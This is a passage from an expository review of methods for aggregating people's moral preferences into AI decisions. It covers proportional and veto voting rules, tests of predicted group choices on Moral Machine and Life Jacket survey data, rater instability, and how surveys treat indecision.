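The three raters get three decisions and the two raters get two. If a group's members agree with each other only some of the time, its guarantee shrinks in proportion. For example, a group with 30% of the raters whose members agree in 50 of 100 decisions is guaranteed 15.

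That entitlement is weaker than it sounds, because a decision counts towards it if just one member of the group approves, and it can be a different member each time. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, two of four raters agree in all eight rounds and are entitled to four decisions, but the condition is met even though each of them approves only two. A stricter condition requires at least one member to approve the full number. *Proportional Approval Voting* meets it by maximising the sum of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u over all raters, where u is the number of decisions a rater approves, so each further decision the same rater approves adds less. But this rule can be applied only when all the decisions are known in advance, which rules it out for emergencies. The *Method of Equal Shares*, which gives every rater an equal budget to spend on decisions, requires only the number of decisions in advance,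 and meets the stricter condition for groups that agree in every round.

Chandak and colleagues also tried the rules on the Moral Machine data. They trained a separate model on the answers from each country, counted each model's top choices in new dilemmas as approval votes, and applied the proportional rules to those votes. For comparison, they trained one model on equal numbers of answers from all the countries. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more equally across countries, except where the countries' models already had very similar preferences. Each country counts as one voter, whatever its population, and its model averages over its citizens, so a group that is a minority in every country would gain little.

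In the five-rater example, the proportional sequence gets 13 approvals over five decisions, compared with 15 under majority rule. Proportional rules are also less consistent, a loss that is harder to measure. Two identical emergencies can end differently because of whose turn it is, which would be hard to explain to the family of the passenger who wasn't chosen. The rules also count every decision equally, so a group could receive its share in cases it hardly cares about. They suit food donations much better than life jackets, since a pantry that misses one delivery can get the next.

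### Letting minorities block an option

Proportional rules compensate a minority in later decisions. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to protect a minority within a single decision. Its method selects the options a society should permit and leaves the final choice among them to someone else. Each rater ranks the options and also says which ones are acceptable.

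They give three reasons for ruling an option out: too few people accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option is available. The first reason leads to a simple threshold, such as acceptance by half of the raters. The threshold applies to each option separately, but it can't distinguish scattered mild objections from a united minority that ranks the option near the bottom.

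For the second reason they define the *Disapproval Veto Core*, based on work by the economist Hervé Moulin. A coalition of s out of n raters can block an option if none of them accepts it and

share of all options that every member prefers to it > 1 − s/n

In the original example of five raters, raters 4 and 5 make up 40% of the group, so to block A they need to agree that more than 60% of the options are better. Both prefer B and C, two of the three options, so they can block A if neither finds it acceptable. Raters 1 to 3 can block C in the same way. Nobody can block B, so this rule permits only B, while plurality picks A. If either rater 4 or rater 5 found A acceptable, the rule would permit A too.

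Moulin proved that no such rule can give coalitions blocking power beyond their proportional share without sometimes ruling out every option. What a coalition can block still depends on which options the researchers list. If they add a fourth passenger almost identical to A, and raters 4 and 5 rank this passenger just above A, the two raters can still block A. They can't block the near-copy, because they rank only half of the options above it.

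Dong and colleagues favour a variant in which a minority's power to block an option also depends on how many raters accept that option. This variant respects all three reasons when combined with a test for clearly better options. In experiments on five datasets, including data on moral decisions, rules that did not account for one of the reasons in theory also violated it in practice.

The method needs information that none of the main datasets provides. The Life Jacket rankings show whom raters 4 and 5 would save last, but not whether they would find saving that person unacceptable. The method may also leave several options on the list. That is fine for a committee choosing among kidney policies, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide who gets the last life jacket.

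## Testing the predictions against real group choices

Averaging, voting and proportional rules all work from predicted preferences, so even a fair rule can give the jacket to the wrong passenger if the predictions are poor. Researchers have tested the combined result in three ways, which differ in what they count as the correct winner:

| Test | Correct winner | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
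| Simulation | the winner under preferences that researchers gave to artificial voters | whether real people resemble the artificial voters |
| Compression test | the winner when all the fitted individual models vote | whether those models are right about anybody |
| Held-out vote test | the winner of a vote that real raters cast | whether the result carries over to other raters |

Noothigattu and colleagues used simulation and a compression test, and Mohsin and colleagues held out real votes.

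An accuracy labelled "group-level" may not measure how well a model predicts a group's choices. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, report group-level accuracies between 87% and 91.5% for choices between kidney patients. They fitted one model to all participants' answers and tested how well it predicted individual answers, but did not work out which patient a majority would choose.

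### Artificial voters with known preferences

Noothigattu and colleagues' simulation, described earlier, checks whether models fitted to artificial voters' answers give the same Borda winner as the voters' true weights. The average for each weight lay somewhere between −1 and 1, and individual voters varied around it with a standard deviation of 1. The researchers tested 100 sets of alternatives in each of 50 runs, and repeated the experiment with one setting changed at a time:

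| Setting | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 alternatives | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 alternatives | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Predictions are more accurate with more voters because some of the errors in the voters' models cancel out. They are less accurate with more features, especially when each voter makes few comparisons. The Moral Machine data have 23 features and only 14 comparisons per voter, a worse combination than in any row of the table, but they also cover 1.3 million voters, which gives independent errors far more opportunity to cancel.

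Real voters would probably be harder to predict from the same amount of data. The artificial voters choose by exactly the formula that the researchers fit, so the model cannot have the wrong form or lack a feature. The artificial voters are also very consistent. With these settings, the typical difference in value between two random alternatives is about five times the noise, so voters pick the alternative that their weights favour about 94% of the time.

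### The averaged model against the individual models

The compression test measures how often one averaged model picks the same winner as a vote among all the individual models. Noothigattu and colleagues first ran it on artificial voters, using the voters' true weights. The winners matched up to 93.9% of the time with five alternatives and up to 96.2% with three.

They then ran it on the models fitted to the Moral Machine data. Letting 1.3 million models vote on every dilemma would take too long, so they estimated the full vote by repeatedly picking a voter at random and drawing a ranking from that voter's model. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with this estimate 98.2% of the time with two alternatives. Agreement fell gradually to 95.1% as they increased the number of alternatives to ten.

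Some of this agreement arises because both sides of the comparison use the same fitted weights. Suppose every voter had answered by coin toss, making the weights pure noise around zero. If the values these weights give to the outcomes are normally distributed, the averaged model and a full vote would still choose the same outcome from a pair at least 79% of the time. Multiplying the 98.2% by the 84.3% from the simulation would also not give an overall accuracy, because the two figures come from different voters.

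### Holding out the Life Jacket votes

Mohsin and colleagues tested their models on votes that people had cast:

1. They set aside the 29 shared scenarios, including the Titanic one.
2. They fitted a model to each rater's remaining 21 pairs.
3. They used the models to predict how the raters would rank the passengers in the shared scenarios.
4. They applied a voting rule to the predicted rankings and to the real ones, breaking ties by a fixed order.
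5. They counted a prediction as correct if both gave the same winner.

They report the share of correct winners for five methods. The numbers in brackets are the corresponding counts out of 29:

| Method | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | 0.52 (15) | 0.59 (17) |
| Decision tree | 0.34 (10) | 0.55 (16) |
| Logistic regression | 0.62 (18) | 0.38 (11) |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.38 (11) | 0.62 (18) |
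| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.38 (11) | 0.62 (18) |

Random guessing would have a one in three chance of getting each three-passenger scenario right and a one in four chance on the Titanic scenario, for an average of about 9.6 out of 29. It would get 18 or more right only about once in 800 attempts, so the best methods did learn something about the groups. Mohsin and colleagues call the accuracy considerably better than random guesses, which is fair for six of the ten scores. The other four are 10 or 11 out of 29, and guessing would get at least 10 right 50% of the time and at least 11 right 35% of the time.

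The best scores are still far below the simulation's. Noothigattu and colleagues' run with three alternatives resembles the Life Jacket test most closely, and its fitted models picked the correct winner 88.8% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter. The Life Jacket models had less data per rater, and real people are less consistent than the artificial voters and may not follow the fitted formula. The targets also differ, because the simulation averages out each voter's noise before determining the correct winner, while each Life Jacket rater ranked the shared passengers only once, so any slips remain in the target.

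### Why the table cannot rank the methods

With 29 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 0.44 to 0.77 for 18 correct answers and about 0.20 to 0.53 for 10. Even the best and worst scores in the table therefore have overlapping intervals, and the differences between 16, 17 and 18 correct under Borda could easily be due to chance.

The scores also change oddly between the voting rules. Logistic regression is right 18 times under plurality and 11 times under Borda, while the networks are right 11 times under plurality and 18 times under Borda. A method can be right under one rule and wrong under the other only if the two rules pick different winners, from either the real or the predicted rankings. This must have happened in at least seven scenarios for each method.

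The way the methods make predictions may be part of the reason. A network that judges passengers two at a time can predict A over B, B over C and C over A. This cycle has no first choice for plurality to count, and Mohsin and colleagues don't explain how they would turn it into a vote. Logistic regression's scores are also the exact reverse of the networks', so an accidental swap of two numbers in the table would also explain its row.

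Mohsin and colleagues suggest that the Borda winner is easier for most models to predict. Four of the five methods score higher under Borda, but the two networks made identical predictions in every scenario, so they count as one piece of evidence.

All five methods got the Titanic scenario right under both rules, so it adds a point to every score in the table. Without it, the decision tree gets 9 of 28 right under plurality, slightly fewer than guessing would get on average.

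The real winners are uncertain too. A group of 25 often differs from the wider population when opinion is close, and a single vote is an unreliable record of even its own members' preferences. Suppose 15 of 25 raters favour A and 10 favour B, and each votes for their favourite 80% of the time. A perfect model of all 25 raters' preferences would predict A, but A would win the real vote only about 77% of the time. The model would be marked wrong the other 23% of the time, even though it had the raters' preferences right.

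### Whether a vote makes up for weak models

The individual models correctly predicted only 62% to 65% of the pairwise choices that were not in their training data. Mohsin and colleagues still conclude that a group's choice can be predicted, because combining many individual models reduces the noise. Whether the noise falls enough depends on the group's size and how divided it is.

Take a choice between two passengers. Let v be the share of raters who really choose A, and let a be the accuracy of each rater's model, with independent errors. The average predicted share for A is then

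1/2 + 2(a − 1/2)(v − 1/2)

With a = 0.64, a real majority of 64% shrinks to a predicted majority of about 54%. In a group of 25, chance can easily overturn a lead that small:

| Real vote | Average predicted vote | Chance of predicting the right winner |
|---|---|---|
| 13–12 | 12.6–12.4 | 52% |
| 16–9 | 13.5–11.5 | 66% |
| 20–5 | 14.6–10.4 | 81% |
| 25–0 | 16–9 | 92% |

For a 16–9 vote, the group prediction is hardly more accurate than the model of one rater. With 673 raters and the same 64% majority, the group prediction would be right 98% of the time. We should therefore expect the success on the Titanic scenario if Mohsin and colleagues are right about large groups, but most of the 28 small groups are too small for the same effect.

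This calculation assumes that models are equally accurate for every rater and that their errors are unrelated. Errors that favour the more popular passenger would improve the group prediction. For example, a model that predicts the majority's choice for everybody is wrong about everyone in the minority but still predicts the right winner. Errors that favour the less popular passenger make the group prediction worse, and adding raters doesn't remove them.

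Language models that stand in for voters can make such shared errors. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people's choices with those of "digital twins", models meant to answer as particular people would. The twins correctly predicted 58% of choices between two options. In the experiments on decoys, they chose the option that the decoy was meant to favour far more often than the people did, so a vote among the twins would be biased toward that option.

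In *General Decision Models* (2026), a model voted in the 2024 presidential election on behalf of simulated Americans built from real social media users. It called 47 of 51 states correctly, counting the District of Columbia as a state. All four misses were states that Donald Trump won and the model gave to Kamala Harris, and earlier simulations with a different language model had leaned the same way. The model did only slightly better than copying the 2020 results, which would have given 45 correct calls because only six states changed sides.

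The Life Jacket data could test the claim about aggregation more directly. The present figures compare accuracy on pairs, where guessing is right 50% of the time, with accuracy on winners, where guessing is right about 33% of the time. The 29 shared scenarios contain 90 pairs of passengers, and we could check whether the models predict the real majority for each pair. If they get clearly more than 65% of these majorities right, combining the models has helped.

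### A better-equipped test from Brazil

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used several of the checks that the Life Jacket test lacks. Its data were 8,719 choices that 267 people made between pairs of policy proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals all came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained language models on the choices of half the participants, along with details such as age, education and political orientation, and predicted the choices of the other half. The best model, Llama 2, was right 76.7% of the time.

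They compared the models with a simple rule that predicts that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose a proposal of Lula's over one from outside his programme, the rule was right 71% of the time, and Llama 2 was right about 15 percentage points more often. The six main language models beat the rule in 21 of 24 such comparisons.

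For the group as a whole, Gudiño and colleagues calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. They then measured how closely a sample's win rates followed those of all 267 people, using R², the square of the correlation. A random sample of 5%, about 13 people, reached an R² of roughly 30%. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the predictions added 7 to 10 percentage points, and with larger samples they helped little. The researchers estimated the reliability of the full group's win rates at 95.4%, so the data would hardly have limited a better model.

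These results support using predictions to fill gaps in a small sample, but a high R² can miss important errors. R² covers all 67 proposals, so a model can score well and still rank the wrong one first. It also stays the same if a model moves every win rate halfway towards 50%, which would make a divisive proposal look uncontroversial. The models were also more accurate for liberal and college-educated participants than for others, a difference that does not show up in a single figure for the group.

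Some groups may have no vote to compare predictions with. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a thesis that includes the Brazilian study, also builds models of Swiss political parties from their members' records. It judges them by whether the models' statements cover a wider range of members' views than the party's official communications do. That is a sensible test of a summary, but it doesn't show whom the group would choose, which someone who has to hand over a life jacket needs to know.

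### Running a more informative test

The existing Life Jacket answers would support a better test, which should begin with baselines. The simplest baseline applies one priority to everybody. Researchers would find the feature and direction that fit the most of the 14,133 training pairs, perhaps "youngest first", and give the jacket in every shared scenario to the passenger whom that rule favours. If the youngest passenger won half of the real votes, this baseline would score 0.50 without modelling any rater, and the lexicographic method's 0.52 under plurality would be a gain of only 0.02. A more demanding baseline is a single model fitted to all the training pairs. If 673 individual models combined by a vote do not predict the group's choices better than this single model, fitting a model to each rater does not improve the prediction.

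The next step is to estimate how high a score could go. One way is to split each group at random into two halves, find each half's winner, and repeat this many times to see how often the halves agree. For 24 raters and two passengers, with ties decided by a coin toss, the answer depends heavily on the margin:

| Real vote | How often two halves agree |
|---|---|
| 14–10 | 55% |
| 16–8 | 89% |
| 18–6 | 99% |

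This estimate is cautious for the whole group because each half has only 12 raters. It is a reasonable ceiling for a model that knows nothing about individual members. A model that has learned from each member's other answers could exceed it. The proper ceiling for that model is how often the same group picks the same winner twice, and measuring this would require raters to answer their shared scenario again.

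Methods should be compared scenario by scenario, counting only the scenarios that exactly one method gets right, because the others don't show which is better. If two methods are equally good, each should win about half of the scenarios counted. Under plurality, logistic regression has 18 correct and the decision tree has 10. If logistic regression was right in all ten of the tree's scenarios and in eight more, the split is 8 to 0, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But if the Titanic scenario was the only one both got right, the split is 17 to 9, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance 17% of the time. The published totals are compatible with both cases. Even the smaller probability somewhat overstates the evidence, since this is the widest gap among many possible comparisons.

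Future surveys need more shared scenarios. Suppose exactly one of two methods is right in 30% of scenarios, and the better method is right in two-thirds of those, which makes it ten percentage points more accurate overall. Researchers would need about 230 shared scenarios, eight times as many as the Life Jacket survey had, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

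Each result should also come with its margin of victory. Micha and Shah, in *Can We Predict the Election Outcome from Sampled Votes?*, simulated elections with 1,000 voters and five alternatives and tried to predict the full final ranking from a sample of votes. Under each of the eight voting rules they tried, 30 votes were enough to predict it at least 98% of the time when voters' rankings clustered around a common order, but at most 4% of the time when all rankings were equally likely. They also prove that for the Borda count and many similar rules, some elections are so close that leaving out a single vote always makes the prediction wrong. Accuracy therefore depends as much on how divided the groups were as on the models, and two studies with different scenarios are hard to compare without the margins.

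For each wrong prediction, researchers can report how many fewer votes the predicted winner received than the real one. Picking a passenger with 9 votes when the real winner had 10 is a much smaller error than picking one with 2 when the winner had 20. Kahng and colleagues found in their simulations that Borda reversals occurred mostly between alternatives with close scores, so a method that often misses by a wide margin probably has a fault other than random noise. Researchers can also list the features of the passengers wrongly predicted to win. If most of them are, say, old or wealthy, the models share a bias.

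Micha and Shah's results suggest another easy check. In the clustered elections, applying the Borda count to 50 sampled votes reproduced the full plurality ranking 99.6% of the time. Applying plurality to the same votes did so only 40% of the time, largely because it left many alternatives tied. Ties matter less when only the winner counts, but researchers could still try the Borda count on the Life Jacket models' predicted rankings to forecast the plurality winner.

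Finally, the models should be tested on new raters as well as new passengers. Mohsin and colleagues predicted choices in new scenarios by raters whose other answers they already had. To test new raters, they could leave out one of the 28 groups, fit a model to the other 27, and predict the missing group's winner from that model alone or together with its raters' age, gender and education, which most raters reported. Repeating this for every group would give a second score for each method on the same scenarios. In Brazil, predictions helped more when the models had some of a person's own choices than when they had only a demographic description. If the same is true of the Life Jacket raters, the gap between the two scores would measure how much less accurate a method is for people who never took the survey.

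## Checking whether the answers express what raters value

A model can predict every vote in a survey and still misrepresent the group, because a vote may not express what the rater values. Some raters would answer differently if asked again next week. Others have no settled view, and some care about the pattern across many decisions, which a single scenario can't show.

### Asking the same question again

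The Life Jacket survey asked each rater every question once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, brought raters back for up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, raters chose between two kidney patients in each of 60 pairs. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions swapped at random and their features in a new order, so that raters would be less likely to recognise them. The results cover the 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second who gave at least 300 answers.

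Boerstler and colleagues define a rater's *stability* on a pair as the share of the rater's answers that favored the patient they chose more often, so it can't fall below 50%. Stability was about 99% on pairs with an obvious answer. On controversial pairs, where raters disagreed with one another, raters went against their own usual answer 10 to 18% of the time. In the second study, only 5 of the 52 raters gave the same answer every time on each of the six pairs.

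Two answers from the same rater conflict more often than these figures suggest. On one pair, 52.9% of all answers chose patient A, and average stability was 86.4%. The published averages imply that two answers from one rater would differ about 20% of the time, and answers from two different raters about 50% of the time. The formula for settled disagreement, given earlier, gives 2 × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.6. Roughly three-fifths of the disagreement on this pair is therefore between people with steady, opposite views, and the rest comes from raters changing their own answers.

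Rushing doesn't seem to explain why raters wavered. On that same pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average to give their less usual answer and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one. They also wavered most when a model of their own answers scored the two patients about equally.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 raters over three to five sessions, using eight features per patient. Raters departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but didn't complete three sessions, so the 404 were probably unusually persistent.

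Both studies also fitted a separate model to each session. In Boerstler and colleagues' data, two such models of the same rater agreed on only about 80% of all possible pairs. Much of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to just 60 answers, since models fitted the same way to an artificial rater who never changed their rule agreed on only 88%. Agreement between models of different raters was nearly as high as for the same rater, at 73 to 75%. But those models used the answers from all sessions and were therefore more precise, so the comparison understates how much more raters agree with themselves than with one another.

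### Telling change from noise

Noise makes a rater's answers hard to predict at any date. If the rater's priorities are changing, a model fitted to early answers also becomes less accurate over time.

Keswani and colleagues split their raters at the median on two measures, how stable their answers were and how stable their fitted models were. For the 153 raters below the median on both, models fitted to the first, third or fourth session made more errors the further ahead they predicted. Models fitted to the second session showed a similar trend that narrowly missed statistical significance. Errors rose less for the other raters.

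The individual models' error rate was also 16 percentage points higher for these 153 raters than for the 147 who were above the median on both measures. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can fully predict someone who gives different answers to the same question.

The steadier raters changed in a different way. Their models relied on fewer features in later sessions. The raters may have grown tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, in which case the early answers are the better guide. Or they may have been working out what they thought, which would favour the later answers. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, so someone has to ask the raters.

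### When noise cancels

Boerstler and colleagues doubt that A is the group's choice in the pair above, because a 52.9% share is a narrow lead when raters change so many answers. But if raters on both sides are equally likely to waver, this only shrinks the lead, as prediction errors did in the previous section, and can't turn a majority in a large group into a minority. If each rater votes against their own favourite 13.6% of the time, a true share of 54% for A appears as 52.9%, so A still wins.

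The simpler reason for doubt about this pair is that only 52 people answered. Even with up to 20 answers from each of them, the standard error of A's share is about five percentage points, compared with about seven if each had answered once. Adding 33 raters and asking everyone once would have reduced the error as much as the repetition did.

Independence between raters isn't enough for the noise to cancel, because errors must also be equally common on both sides. Keswani and colleagues found that raters whose models used more features were less stable. Suppose A's supporters weigh several considerations, while B's follow a simple rule such as "longest wait first". A's supporters will probably waver more, so A will lose more votes than B. The table starts from a population in which 55% favour A:

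| Errors | A's share of the vote | Do more raters help? | Does repeating the question help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of raters on each side vote against their favourite | 53.5% | yes | yes |
| 20% of A's supporters and 5% of B's do so | 46% | no | yes |
| The question's wording moves the same 20% of A's supporters to B every time | 44% | no | no |

In the second case, a survey that asked the question five times and counted each rater's more frequent answer would give A 52%. In the third case, repeating the question would not change the result, because each rater's answer never changes. Stable answers can therefore still be biased.

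A survey can turn some shared biases into harmless noise. If people tend to pick the patient on the left, randomizing the positions makes this tendency equally likely to help either patient. No such remedy exists for a prejudice that most raters share. Conitzer and colleagues' hope that individual moral mistakes cancel out therefore applies only to the first case in the table.

### Allowing raters not to choose

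Some of the wavering may come from people who don't want to choose at all. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups to make 15 choices between kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also flip a coin, which they did 30% of the time.

Researchers who collect such answers have to decide how to count the coin flips. They could ignore them or give each patient half a vote. Over all 15 questions, the results were:

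| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters had to choose | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Coin flips ignored | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin flips counted as half-votes | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

The first row lies about halfway between the other two. If people flipped coins only when they were indifferent, we would expect them to split evenly when forced to choose, and the first row would match the third. To produce the forced result, those who would have flipped a coin must have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time. Many of them apparently leaned one way but preferred not to act on it.

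The difference between the rows is statistically significant, but the test overstates the evidence because it treats each person's 15 answers as independent. How researchers treat indecision can also change the winner. In an invented example from McElfresh and colleagues, 16 people choose X over Y by 10 votes to 6 when they must pick one. When they may decline, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people are undecided.

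*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports that people chose the coin at broadly similar rates across scenarios, although nine of the 14 pairs differed in only one feature. If people used the coin only for close calls, we would expect its use to cluster in a few pairs. Some may choose it because they think a feature, such as a patient's drinking, shouldn't count. Others may want every patient to have an equal chance or, as McElfresh and colleagues note from earlier research, may not want to "play god".

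Predicting who will decline to choose is difficult. Dickerson and colleagues trained models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more. A decision tree predicted 78% of the answers when people had to choose, and 64% when they could also flip a coin. Some of that drop is expected because the coin flip adds a third possible answer.

Language models that the researchers trained on the same data learned to choose the coin flip, but mostly in cases where the person had picked a patient. They missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Without this training, the language models in the study, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, rarely chose the coin flip, however the researchers worded the option. A survey that used such models in place of people would hide most of the people's indecision.

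### Indifference and conflict

A rater may be undecided because hardly anything separates two patients, or because strong reasons favour each of them. McElfresh and colleagues write down a model for each case. Both give a score to each of the three responses and turn the scores into probabilities in the way that Plackett-Luce fills first place. In both, the coin has a fixed score λ. They differ in the score for choosing a patient:

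- In the *difference model*, the score is the patient's total advantage, summed over all features.
- In the *conflict model*, the score is the patient's smallest advantage on any feature, which is negative if the patient is worse on even one.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the patients differ on two features. In one pair, they are nearly alike, with A ahead by 0.2 on the first feature and behind by 0.1 on the second. In another pair, A is ahead by 2.1 on the first and behind by 2.0 on the second. A's total advantage is 0.1 in both pairs.

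| | Nearly alike | Large opposing advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a coin flip, difference model | 45% | 45% |
| Probability of a coin flip, conflict model | 49% | 86% |

The difference model and the Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish the pairs because both use only the total. The conflict model can, but it is too sensitive to conflict, because a single trivial disadvantage prevents a clear choice.

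Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, avoid this by adding up the reasons for each side separately. If the reasons for A total a and those for B total b, a rater is indifferent when a + b is below some threshold, and conflicted when a + b is above it and the difference between a and b is small relative to the sum. For example, totals of 0.05 and 0.04 would normally mean indifference, and 0.45 and 0.40 would mean conflict.

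Whether a rater is indifferent or conflicted affects what a group should do with the answer. An indifferent rater loses nothing if others decide, and giving each patient half a vote represents that rater fairly. A conflicted rater thinks something important is lost whichever patient is chosen. If many raters are conflicted about the same kind of case, that is a reason to have a person decide such cases instead of a formula.

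### What indecision adds to a model

When people must choose while undecided, how they settle on an answer can distort the fitted weights. Flanigan and Si simulated raters choosing between patients with five features, and gave them three ways of resolving indecision: tossing a coin, following their most important feature, or picking the patient most like themselves. The errors in the weights reached 14 to 24% of the largest possible error.

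The average decision based on the fitted weights was affected much less, losing between 0.5% and 2.6% of what was at stake. The worst single decision lost 17% to 39%. Both losses were largest for raters who favoured people like themselves, because that error pushes the weights in a consistent direction.

Allowing "undecided" as an answer avoids the distortion, and it also made learning faster in the simulations. Suppose a rater compares a patient who is ten years younger with one whose survival chance would rise by 20 points more. If the rater picks the younger patient, we learn only that the rater values ten years of youth more than 20 points of survival. An "undecided" answer tells us much more about the weights, because it means the rater values the two about equally.

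The computer chose each question to be as informative as possible, and Flanigan and Si measured the total error in the weights on a scale from 0 to 2. With a moderate amount of indecision, the results after 100 questions were:

| How the survey treats indecision | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Uses "undecided" as an answer | 0.014 |
| Requires a choice, which the rater makes exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes | 0.16 |
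| Discards the questions on which the rater is undecided | 0.34 |

With "undecided" as an answer option, the error was below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which is few enough for a real survey. Separate buttons for indifference and conflict barely reduced the error further, so they are worth adding only if someone will use the distinction.

These savings are probably overstated. The simulated raters reported their indecision accurately apart from some random noise, while real people might press the button to avoid thinking. Flanigan and Si also point out that the benefit may be smaller when a survey draws its questions at random, as the Life Jacket survey did. When the simulated raters were undecided about nearly everything, forced choices of the ideal kind worked better.

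### Priorities about the whole pattern

Some moral priorities concern how a rule decides many cases together. Suppose a charity has two deliveries of medicine for two villages. North has 60% of the people and South has 40%, and a rater wants each village's share of the deliveries to match its population. We can score a plan by how far it misses that target:

score = −(North's share − 0.6)² − (South's share − 0.4)²

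One delivery to each village scores −0.02, two to North score −0.32, and two to South score −0.72. Now a survey asks where the first delivery should go, and says nothing about the second:

| If the second delivery goes to | First to North | First to South | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | −0.32 | −0.02 | South, by 0.30 |
| South | −0.02 | −0.72 | North, by 0.70 |

The right answer for one delivery depends on where the other goes. A rater who averages over both possibilities prefers North by 0.20, and gives the same answer when the survey asks about the second delivery. A model fitted to these answers predicts that the rater always prefers North. Using it to allocate the deliveries would send both to North, although the rater would much rather send one to each village.

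If the villages are the same size, the two rows cancel exactly and the rater's concern for fair shares has no effect on the answers. Flanigan and Si prove that nobody can then learn how much weight the rater gives to fair shares by asking about single cases, however many questions they ask. Suppose fair shares make up 90% of what the rater cares about, and short trips, which favour North, make up the other 10%. The rater will answer "North" both times, just as someone who cares only about short trips would. If fair shares and short trips each earn up to one point before weighting, the fitted plan scores 0.10 by the rater's own standards, while one delivery to each village would have scored 0.95.

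Equal treatment raises the same difficulty. It requires a rule to decide two cases alike if they differ only in, say, a patient's race. Choosing patient A in both cases satisfies this requirement, and so does choosing patient B in both, so equal treatment gives no reason to choose either patient in a single case.

The proof assumes that raters treat all possible patterns of other decisions alike when they answer. Real raters may have a particular pattern in mind, such as the answers they have just given. Someone who has sent three deliveries to North may choose South next to balance them. Flanigan and Si note that a model that treats every case separately would count this as inconsistency. This could explain some of the instability in the repeated surveys, but neither study tested for it.

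### How earlier decisions change later ones

A survey can include the pattern by describing it. In *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, Chen, Williams and colleagues asked 33 online workers to imagine an epidemic with too few doses of a cure. Each of the 20 questions showed two plans for giving the doses to different groups over three phases, and how many people in each group would be cured, die or remain at risk. The six groups overlapped and included the elderly, people with dependents, essential workers and people who had followed public health advice.

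Chen and colleagues fitted a model in which a group's priority can run out:

value = Σ wᵢ × min(xᵢ, cᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the share of group i that has received the cure, wᵢ is the group's weight, and cᵢ is the share at which the rater considers the group sufficiently served. Suppose people with dependents have wᵢ = 3 and cᵢ = 40%, and the elderly have wᵢ = 2 and cᵢ = 90%. People with dependents come first until 40% of them have received the cure, and then the elderly come first. A model with fixed weights would keep putting people with dependents first.

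In the averaged results, people with dependents had the highest priority at the start. Once many of them were cured, the elderly and those who had followed health advice moved ahead. The reasons raters wrote after each choice generally matched the priorities in their fitted models.

This is thin evidence that past decisions change what people want. Chen and colleagues say that the sample is too small for statistical significance. In their formula, a group's weight can stay the same or drop to zero but never rise, which makes part of the result likely in advance. Also, once most of a group is cured, fewer of its members remain in danger, so a rater who only wants to save lives might turn to another group too. To isolate a concern for fairness, the survey would have to vary who received earlier doses while keeping everyone's present risk the same.

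### What people said they were doing

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee and discussed which features should count. They then chose between the patients in three pairs and explained why. Many described steps that a weighted sum of features can't reproduce.

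Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before comparing it. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others counted waiting time only from about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Several ignored differences they thought too small to matter.

The importance of one feature often depended on another. Two participants considered a patient's children only if the children or the patient was young. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. That weight depends on both patients, so no model that scores each patient separately can represent it. The two-stage models described earlier can represent the thresholds and some of the simpler interactions.

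Participants also gave different reasons for using the same feature. Some counted obesity against a patient because it makes surgery riskier, and others because they held patients partly responsible for it. Both groups would give identical answers in a survey that lists only a patient's weight. They would disagree about a patient whose obesity has a genetic cause, and their earlier answers would not predict this.

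Four participants changed their minds during the interview about what should count. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted facts that the descriptions left out. One participant chose a patient partly because ten more years might let a child grow up with a parent, though the description gave only the number of dependents and not their ages. The participant added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, in the transcripts of 18 of the 20 interviews.

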